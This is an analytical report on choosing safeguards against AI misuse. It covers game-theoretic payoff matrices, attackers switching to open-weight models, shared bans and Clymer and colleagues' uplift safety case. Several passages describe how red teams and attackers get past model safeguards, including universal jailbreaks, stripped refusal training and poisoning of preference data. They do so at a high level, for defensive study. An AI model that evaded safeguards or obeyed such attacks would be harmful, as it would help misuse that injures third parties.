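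Anthropic has also started charging for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks. As of September 2026, the charge applied to requests that the biology, distillation and frontier AI development filters stopped before the model produced any output. If an attacker pays f for each blocked attempt, the payoff from attack j is Gⱼ(1 − Aᵢⱼ) − fAᵢⱼ, which equals Gⱼ − (Gⱼ + f)Aᵢⱼ. The reweighting proof still works, with Gⱼ + f in place of Gⱼ as the amount at stake and Gⱼ as the payoff when nothing stops the attack. Legitimate users also pay for wrongly blocked requests, so Anthropic limits the charge to the filters with the fewest false positives. At Fable 5's launch price, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) would cost one cent. That might discourage somebody who automates millions of attempts, but not an extortionist who needs only a few.

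Landolt and colleagues also model the attacker as someone who wants only to do damage. They argue that this gives an upper bound on harm, because an attacker with costs would attack less. That is right for any one release policy, but the benefit of giving defenders access first is the difference in harm between two policies, and subtracting one upper bound from the other doesn't give an upper bound on that difference. A head start prevents less harm than the model predicts if high costs would have deterred most attackers anyway, and could prevent more if the head start itself makes attacks unprofitable.

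## Attackers who can switch to another model

Strong safeguards may drive an attacker away from one service without preventing the crime. The attacker can go to a rival developer, download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, or do without AI. Criminologists call this displacement. The game has only two players, so its payoff matrix counts harm that moves elsewhere as harm prevented.

### Staying or leaving

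Suppose full success is worth 1 to an attacker. Let m be the safeguards' miss rate for attacks on this model, and let a be the attacker's expected gain from the best alternative. An attacker who must choose between this model and the alternative can expect to gain max(m, a).

Suppose harm is proportional to the attacker's gain, and an unprotected alternative is worth 0.10 to the novice in the example deployment (an invented number, like the deployment's others). The monitoring portfolio misses 20% of the novice's attempts, so the novice stays and causes expected harm of 0.20. The filter portfolio misses 5%, so the novice leaves and causes expected harm of 0.10 elsewhere. In the developer's matrix, expected harm is 0.15 lower with the filter portfolio than with the monitoring portfolio, but the total harm to society is only 0.10 lower.

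Displacement can change which portfolio is better. If the alternative is also worth 0.10 to the criminal group, the filter portfolio leads to less total harm only when novices make up more than 69% of attackers, compared with 62% without it.

The value of the alternative depends on how far it lags behind the developer's model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it halves with every two months of lag:

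| Lag in months | Value of alternative | Harm with monitoring portfolio | Harm with filter portfolio | Benefit of filter portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.177 | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.112 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.150 |

At four months, the novice leaves under either portfolio, so the choice between them makes no difference to society. At ten months, the novice always stays, and the payoff matrix is correct.

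Switching also takes effort. If that effort lowers the novice's payoff by 0.06, an alternative worth 0.10 yields only 0.04. The novice then stays even under the filter portfolio, and society gets the full 0.15. But the effort doesn't reduce the harm the novice does after switching. If the developer improved the filter portfolio until it missed only 0.03, the novice would switch and expected harm would rise from 0.05 to 0.10.

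The formula also assumes that the attacker can't try both models. If a failed attempt has no downside, the novice will try this model first and the alternative if that fails, which makes expected harm m + (1 − m)a. With a at 0.10, expected harm is 0.28 for the monitoring portfolio and 0.145 for the filter portfolio, a difference of 0.135. Displacement then removes only a tenth of the filter portfolio's advantage. Most real attackers are probably somewhere between these two cases, since failed attempts take time and can lead to a ban.

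### How far open-weight models lag

Estimates from 2026 mostly put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, compared models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

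Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. The gap in general ability may be smaller. Epoch AI put it at an average of four months between January and May 2026. However, public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

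The newest evidence concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in October before releasing its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a general index.

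The value of a depends on the attacker's task as well as the lag in months. In July, Kimi K3, the previous Moonshot model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated corporate attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, according to NIST, the US standards agency. That is about 60% as many steps, but an attacker who stops at step 17 may gain almost nothing. For writing a scam message, an older model may be as good as the newest, so a could be close to 1 whatever the lag.

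Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. These savings matter most to attackers who pay for many attempts.

### Safeguards after the download

Of the four kinds of safeguard, only refusal training is part of the model that people download, and AISI says that anyone with the weights can often reverse it easily. Filters, monitoring and access controls work only while someone controls access to the model. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had request screening, monitoring and refusal training, but critics told Baptista and Chen that these become harder to enforce after release.

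The safeguards are often weaker even before anyone removes them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but a US government centre also found weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) reports that its safeguards allowed help with developing exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of US models, though they appeared potentially more robust than the safeguards on other Chinese open-weight models.

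A developer can instead withhold dangerous abilities from the model itself. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over that model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker could recover about half of what Moonshot removed by switching to it.

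### Attackers who use several models

Some attackers use more than one model. OpenAI banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT to refine phishing software they wanted to run on DeepSeek. The influence operation, probably Russian, that came back after a ban used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic separately caught the same attacker.

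In the first two cases, the attackers combined models rather than leaving one because its safeguards worked. These cases are therefore evidence that switching is easy, but not that safeguards cause it. The formula max(m, a) also doesn't account for combining models, since two models together may be worth more to an attacker than either alone.

### Is one developer's spending futile?

Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the larger threat comes from open models that criminals run privately. Saxe says that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A criminal could manage a team of agents through each stage of a break-in without any developer seeing it. If so, a developer that blocks these criminals pushes them towards models that nobody can monitor, while its safeguards still wrongly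 refuse some requests from legitimate customers.

In the example deployment, if the alternative is worth 0.40 to both attacker types, portfolio 6 is as good for society as any other portfolio the developer can afford. This portfolio adds logging and verified access to refusal training. It costs 6 units, and spending the remaining 4 units of the budget on more safeguards would waste them, because it would only move harm elsewhere.

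The case for spending on safeguards even though attackers can switch models is strongest for the most capable models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the best closed models still had a clear advantage in sustained operations, where a model has to recover from setbacks. An attacker can't get that advantage by downloading an open model. By the same reasoning, safeguards on a model weaker than the best open one protect society very little, even if they score well in the payoff matrix.

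Delaying attackers also reduces harm if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses. Suppose a new ability would let attackers do 10 units of harm a month until defenders fix the weaknesses it exposes, which takes eight months. If safeguards keep attackers from using the ability until an open model catches up after five months, total harm falls from 80 units to 30. If the open model catches up after two months, total harm falls only to 60. In both cases all the attackers eventually switch to the open model, but they have less time to do harm before the weaknesses are fixed.

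During the restricted release of Mythos Preview, defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users stay exposed until they receive the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

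Open models help defenders too. Z.ai argues that small security teams should have strong tools. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic quoted in the article counters that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

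On balance, attackers' ability to switch to another model is a good reason to spend less on preventing crimes that any model can help with, but a weak reason to spend less on preventing misuse of abilities that only the best closed models have.

### Defenders who don't coordinate

Game theorists have studied what happens when several defenders face the same attacker. The loss depends on whether they share a goal.

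*Defender (Mis)coordination in Security Games*, by Jiang, Procaccia and colleagues, gives an example in which one guard can cover target 1 or 2 and another can cover target 2 or 3. If the guards coordinate, they can choose at random which target to leave open, so each target is protected two thirds of the time. If they randomise separately, they sometimes both cover target 2. Let p be the probability that each guard covers the target only that guard can reach. Target 2 is open when both guards are elsewhere, which has probability p², so protecting all three targets equally requires p = 1 − p². Each target is then protected with probability of about 0.618, and coordination raises this to two thirds, an improvement of about 8%.

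The loss can be much larger. With equally valuable targets, the worst-case ratio between coordinated and uncoordinated results is at least 4/3 and at most about 1.58, but with unequal targets it has no upper limit. Jiang and colleagues also simulated two patrol boats in the port of Boston. When target values were similar, the average ratio never exceeded 1.038. When some targets were far more valuable than others, it reached 1.434. It rose to 3.347 when the defenders planned one after another in the worst order, each without allowing for those who would plan later.

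These games fit some of the work AI developers do. If safety teams at two companies study the same new attack, they may leave another unstudied, and either team's discovery could help both companies. The games fit safeguards less well, because a filter at one company doesn't protect another company's model.

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) studies defenders who each care only about their own targets. In the simplest version, each of n defenders has one target, which is worth v to its defender and costs c to protect. The attacker hits the least protected target, so each defender can divert the attacker to another target by protecting its own slightly more than the rest. If v is at least c, the only equilibrium is for every defender to protect its target fully.

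If v = 10 and c = 4, five defenders spend 20 in total to prevent a single loss of 10. As a group, they would be better off if nobody protected anything. The ratio of their total spending to that loss is nc/v, which grows with the number of defenders, although it stays below a fixed limit in a more general version of the game.

The game does not show that AI developers should drop their safeguards, because it has only one attack, whereas AI services face many, and its defenders bear the whole loss. The victims of an AI-assisted fraud bear most of the loss, so v may be small for the developer even when the harm to society is large. If v is less than c, the simple game has no exact equilibrium, and in the closest approximation each defender protects its target with probability v/c. A developer that bears little of the harm would then protect too little. This prediction seems to fit the large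 differences in safeguards between real companies better.

Lou and colleagues also consider linked targets, where a successful attack on one can spread to others. Protecting one target then helps its neighbours as well as diverting attackers towards them, and defenders may invest too little in protection. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models creates a similar link, because a company that finds and reports it also protects its rivals.

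### Common standards and shared reports

When an attacker can choose among several services, their expected gain is the highest miss rate among those services or the value of the best outside alternative, whichever is larger. Suppose a rival offers an equally capable model but misses 0.30 of the novice's attempts. The novice will use the rival's model whether the developer chooses the filter portfolio or the monitoring portfolio, so the developer's choice has no effect on harm. If a common standard forced the rival to reduce its miss rate to 0.10, the developer's choice would again affect harm, which would be 0.20 under the monitoring portfolio and 0.10 under the filter portfolio.

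Tightening the standard below 0.10 wouldn't help against this novice as long as an open-weight model is still worth 0.10 to them. A standard that covers only closed models therefore has a limited effect. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

Standards for open models would have to take effect before release. Developers could agree to remove dangerous training data. Moonshot did this, and it would work better if its rivals did too. Developers could also agree to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four to seven months, but a longer delay would add directly to the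 time defenders have.

Shared reporting changes a different part of the model, the chance that an attacker who fails at one service succeeds at the next. Suppose two developers both use the monitoring portfolio, and an attacker makes one attempt at each until one succeeds. As before, a failed attempt leads to a ban with probability 0.8 for the criminal group and 0.2 for the novice. If the second developer blocks everyone the first has banned, the chances of success are:

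| Attacker | One service | Two services, no sharing | Two services, shared bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.328 |
| Criminal group | 0.08 | 0.154 | 0.095 |

Sharing removes most of the criminal group's gain from a second service, but it does little to stop novices, because monitoring rarely catches them. It works only if the second developer can recognise the attacker, who may be using a new account or a stolen key. A legitimate user banned by mistake would also lose access to other companies' services, so developers would need a way to correct errors.

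The reports that developers already publish are a weaker form of sharing. In June 2025, OpenAI welcomed those from Google and Anthropic because they added to what was known about misuse. Such reports can help a developer decide which attacker types to include in its matrix, but they appear after an investigation, too late to stop a banned attacker from opening an account with another developer the same day.

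## Choosing safeguards without a zero-sum game

A payoff matrix records how often safeguards stop an attempt. A developer could instead estimate how much work the safeguards create for attackers, and how many attackers would give up rather than do it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds a method on these two quantities and describes how a hypothetical developer would apply it.

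A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim is supported by smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Here the main claim is that an AI assistant adds less expected harm than some threshold T, which the developer might set in deaths or dollars a year. The developer supports this by arguing that the assistant could do serious damage only by helping novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) along one known route, that the safeguards keep the risk from that route below T, and that the safeguards will stay in place.

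### Measuring the work

Experts on the threat first write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected model would give). The result for each tester is a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent.

Constant bans would disrupt the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The testers face the other safeguards together, so the developer doesn't have to multiply the scores of safeguards that may overlap.

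The estimate depends on how motivated the testers are. Clymer and colleagues would pay contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk, drop those who do much worse than the rest, and hire nobody who owns shares in the developer. Testers may use anything a novice could get, including other people's published methods. They also keep working after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses.

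### From time to expected harm

Let p₀(t) be the probability that an attempt succeeds after t weeks of work if the developer doesn't release the assistant. Let p₁(t) be the same probability with an unprotected assistant, and p₂(t) with a protected one. Experts estimate the first two curves, and the red team's results turn p₁ into p₂:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q).

Here r is a number of requests, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for r requests. A novice facing safeguards makes the same progress as one without them, but E(r) later.

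The developer also needs to know how long people will keep trying. Let f(t) be the probability density of the time they are willing to spend, a the expected number of attempts a year, and D the expected damage from a success. The risks without the assistant and with the protected one are

R₀ = aD ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt,

R₂ = aD ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt,

and the assistant's uplift, the harm it adds, is U = R₂ − R₀.

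The printed equation for R₀ has p₁ in place of p₀. This appears to be a typo, since Clymer and colleagues define p₀ but never use it in their equations. As printed, the equation would compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one, so good safeguards would make the uplift negative.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year, and anyone who works for long enough succeeds. All the numbers are invented:

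| Situation | Weeks to succeed | Share who persist that long | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 | 1% | 1 | |
| Unprotected assistant | 4 | 30% | 30 | 29 |
| Protected assistant | 10 | 5% | 5 | 4 |

The safeguards reduce the added successes from 29 to 4 by adding six weeks of work, which most people aren't willing to do. They don't make success impossible for anyone. The misprinted equation would give an uplift of 5 − 30 = −25, which would mean that releasing the assistant prevented 25 crimes.

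The risk can be much greater than an average delay of six weeks suggests. If half the attackers need one week to get past the safeguards and the other half need eleven, the average is still six, but success takes a total of either 5 weeks or 15. If 22% of people would persist for 5 weeks and 2% for 15, there are 12 successes a year instead of 5. This is why E(r) is a random variable in the model, and why a developer should use the full distribution of the red team's times, not just the average.

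### Six assumptions

The uplift model assumes that:

1. Novices can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time success takes.
5. Novices send a protected assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one.
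6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk. This takes some care, because the second assumption implies that 100 people a year will try whether success takes 4 weeks or 20. A crime that becomes five times quicker would probably attract more people. If releasing the protected assistant raised the number of attempts to 150, it would add 7.5 − 1 = 6.5 successes instead of 4.

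Independence matters because attackers share what they find. If the six weeks of extra work are a single search for a universal jailbreak, and somebody publishes the jailbreak, the next attacker can skip the search and succeed in about four weeks.

The fifth assumption can easily understate the risk. Suppose an attempt takes ten weeks, with four spent making 40 requests at ten a week and six spent getting past the safeguards, and ten of the requests account for three of those six weeks. An attacker who could find those ten answers in a textbook within a week would need only seven weeks: three for the other requests, three to get past the safeguards and one for the textbook. If 12% of people would persist for seven weeks, the assistant adds 11 successes, not 4. Letting testers choose the order of their requests, as Clymer and colleagues do, addresses part of this problem.

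### A threshold instead of a budget

A developer using Léveillé and Jaskolka's method looks for the best portfolio it can afford, while an uplift model lets it look for the cheapest portfolio that keeps added harm below T. Here are the example deployment's portfolios, with invented times for the same 100 attempts. Two portfolios are left out because they only add logging, which causes no delay by itself.

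| Safeguards added to refusal training | Cost | Weeks to succeed | Share who persist | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 22% | 21 |
| Filter | 6 | 8 | 9% | 8 |
| Logging, verified access | 6 | 7 | 12% | 11 |
| Logging, monitoring | 7 | 6 | 17% | 16 |
| Filter, logging, verified access | 10 | 10 | 5% | 4 |
| Logging, monitoring, verified access | 10 | 8 | 9% | 8 |
| Filter, logging, monitoring | 11 | 9 | 7% | 6 |
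| All four | 14 | 13 | 3% | 2 |

With a budget of 10, the developer picks the filter portfolio, which adds 4 successes, whether or not 4 is acceptable. With a threshold, the answer depends on T:

- If T is 10 successes a year, refusal training and the filter are enough, and the developer saves 4 units.
- If T is 5, it needs the filter portfolio.
- If T is 3, it needs all four additional safeguards, so it has to find 4 more units or not release the model.
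- If T is 1, no portfolio is good enough.

A budget rule always selects some portfolio, so a developer can't use it to conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. A threshold rule allows that conclusion but requires much better information. The developer can rank these portfolios by knowing only which one delays attackers longest, but comparing one with the threshold T also requires the number of attempts, the damage from each success and the share of people who persist. If there are actually 200 attempts a year, the filter portfolio adds 8 successes and no longer meets a threshold of 5.

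The developer can also reduce harm without adding safeguards. Measures that make society more resilient, such as fixing flaws in critical software, can lower D, the damage from each success. If they halved D, the model would add no more harm with the filter portfolio than it would with all four additional safeguards at the current D.

Risk has to stay below T after release as well. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month, if necessary by restricting access. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still have weeks of other work to do. In the example above, somebody halfway through a ten-week attempt when the jailbreak appears would still need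 two more weeks. Responding within a month wouldn't help against a crime that takes only a few days, and they leave such threats to future work.

### What each method leaves out

| | Zero-sum game | Uplift model |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about safeguards | Share of each kind of attack that a portfolio stops | Time needed to get past the safeguards |
| Evidence about attackers | A profile, a mix of types, or none for the worst case | Number of attempts, persistence, damage, and success with and without the assistant |
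| Attackers' choice of attack | Included when the developer solves for an equilibrium | Left out |
| Effort and deterrence | Left out | Included through persistence |

The uplift model covers only one route to harm. If better safeguards make that route slow, some attackers will take another, but the model counts them as having given up. A developer could run the model separately for each route and add up the results, but the total would still leave out people who switch routes. The model's result therefore depends on the claim that only one route is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues note that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes, and suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get help with those, they probably can't get help with the rest.

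The basic game, by contrast, lets an attacker choose freely among the attacks but doesn't account for the attacker getting tired. The developer could partly fix this by including the attacker's effort and other burdens in the payoffs, as in the earlier examples of deterrence, but would have to estimate them. The red team measures a large part of them directly.

Unlike the payoff matrix, the uplift model also accounts for rival models, because its baseline is the world without this assistant. Suppose an open-weight model lets people succeed in 12 weeks, and 4% persist that long. Five people a year still succeed with the protected assistant available, but it adds only 1 of those successes. If the open model takes only 8 weeks, 9 people succeed without the assistant and the formula gives 5 − 9 = −4. That can't be right, since attackers could use the faster model. A developer should replace p₂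 with the larger of p₂ and p₀, which makes the uplift zero. Even then, a developer's measured uplift falls whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, so a low figure doesn't mean that the world is safe.

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", which they think is generally better than no model. They also warn that combining too many cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The estimates of persistence are probably the weakest part because, although a red team can measure how long the work takes, no test can measure how many would-be criminals would keep going for ten weeks.

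### Evasion time as the game's payoff

A developer could combine the two methods by using the red team's times to fill in a payoff matrix. Suppose attackers can make direct requests or run a campaign. Each cell gives the invented number of weeks to succeed and, in brackets, the share of people who would persist that long:

| | Direct requests | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Filter portfolio | 10 weeks (5%) | 5 weeks (22%) |
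| Monitoring portfolio | 8 weeks (9%) | 13 weeks (3%) |

Weeks of delay are a poor choice of payoff. The mix with the best guaranteed average uses each portfolio half the time and delays attackers by nine weeks on average, whichever attack they choose. But if everyone runs a campaign, 12.5% succeed under this mix, compared with at most 9% under the monitoring portfolio alone. The other portfolio cuts the delay for campaigns from 13 weeks to 5, which lets many more people succeed than its extra two weeks against direct requests stop.

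The share of people who succeed is a better measure. With it, the best mix uses the filter portfolio with probability 6/23 (about 0.26), and about 8% of people succeed whichever attack they use.

Even that figure assumes that people choose an attack without considering how patient they are. Somebody willing to spend six weeks can't succeed with direct requests under either portfolio, so they will run a campaign and hope to face the filter. Somebody willing to spend nine weeks will make direct requests and hope to face monitoring. To account for this, the developer can treat each level of patience as a separate attacker type and use the linear program for several types. About 11.3% of attackers then succeed against the 6/23 mix, and the developer does best with the monitoring portfolio alone, which limits the success rate to 9%.

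This combined game would include both effort and the choice of attack, but a red team would have to measure how long every attack takes against every portfolio, and one measurement may take weeks. To limit the work, a developer could start with the two or three portfolios it is seriously considering.

### Security games for auditing and testing

Kim and colleagues propose a different use of game theory, applying Stackelberg security games to three decisions about AI. Their paper is a research agenda and contains no experiments or worked solution.

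The first decision is which training data to audit. Developers train models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and an attacker who supplies some of those judgements can corrupt the model. Kim and colleagues cite work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of such data meaningfully changed a model's answers. A developer that can recheck only some of the data would commit to a random auditing plan that favours the data that could do the most damage.

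The second is which subjects to assign to the people and weaker models that test a system before release. Errors may be more common in coding than in medicine but less harmful, so the developer has to weigh frequency against damage. The developer would use the game to assign reviewers to subjects, and the reviewers would then red-team the system.

The third is deciding which model should handle each task when a company runs several models with different costs and weaknesses. An attacker looks for tasks that the company has given to a less capable model. This is the closest to choosing misuse safeguards, although the company is choosing among models rather than safeguards.

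Kim and colleagues are frank about the difficulties:

- For auditing, the developer has to estimate how much harm each piece of corrupted data would cause, although the data are noisy and change over time, and the people supplying them may collude. Attackers may also see part of the auditing plan.
- For testing, the payoffs have to reflect rare disasters as well as average error. Human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes, and many tasks combine several skills, so they don't divide neatly into targets. There are also few data on attackers.
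- For deployment, the system has to decide in real time while it is still learning how risky each model is. The range of possible tasks is open-ended, and the payoffs can shift quickly.

The testing proposal looks the most promising of the three. A developer can count its reviewers and move them between subjects, as an airport moves its patrols, whereas a filter or an identity check usually covers many attacks at once. A random testing plan also doesn't give customers weaker protection on some days than on others.

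Kim and colleagues let the adversary represent either a malicious person or nature, meaning whatever failure would be worst. Nature doesn't observe a testing plan and can't be deterred by it, so when nature is the adversary, the game is just planning for the worst case. A developer with good data on where failures occur should plan from those data instead.

### How developers say they decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases safeguard requirements on capability thresholds. If a model has High capability in a dangerous area, OpenAI doesn't deploy it until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

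OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new legal requirements, has a similar rule. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model without further measures if the risk remaining after safeguards is above acceptable levels. The framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Those figures only define how severe an incident must be, so they don't provide a value for T, which also requires a limit on how likely it may be. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and adds safety margins when it assesses the remaining risk.

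OpenAI applied its rule to Astra in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company had already made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs and for Astra whenever it uses tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs. Although it covers dangerous behaviour by the models as well as misuse by customers, it illustrates that under a threshold rule, once a model is capable enough, monitoring no longer competes with other safeguards for a share of the budget.

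Requiring evidence that safeguards work may delay a model's release. According to OpenAI's November 2026 statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, as summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release. Outsiders also test the most capable models' protections against misuse. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards.

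Both leading developers are also moving towards the kind of argument Clymer and colleagues describe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", though it is about training, not misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides for regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, into eight main claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

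Neither company appears to choose its safeguards by solving a game or to have published an uplift calculation with numbers for attempts, persistence and damage. However, Anthropic has automated the search for jailbreaks in some of its filters, and such a system could supply the attacker's best replies in the double oracle method. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set out to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It announced in October 2026 that it had succeeded, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons filters.
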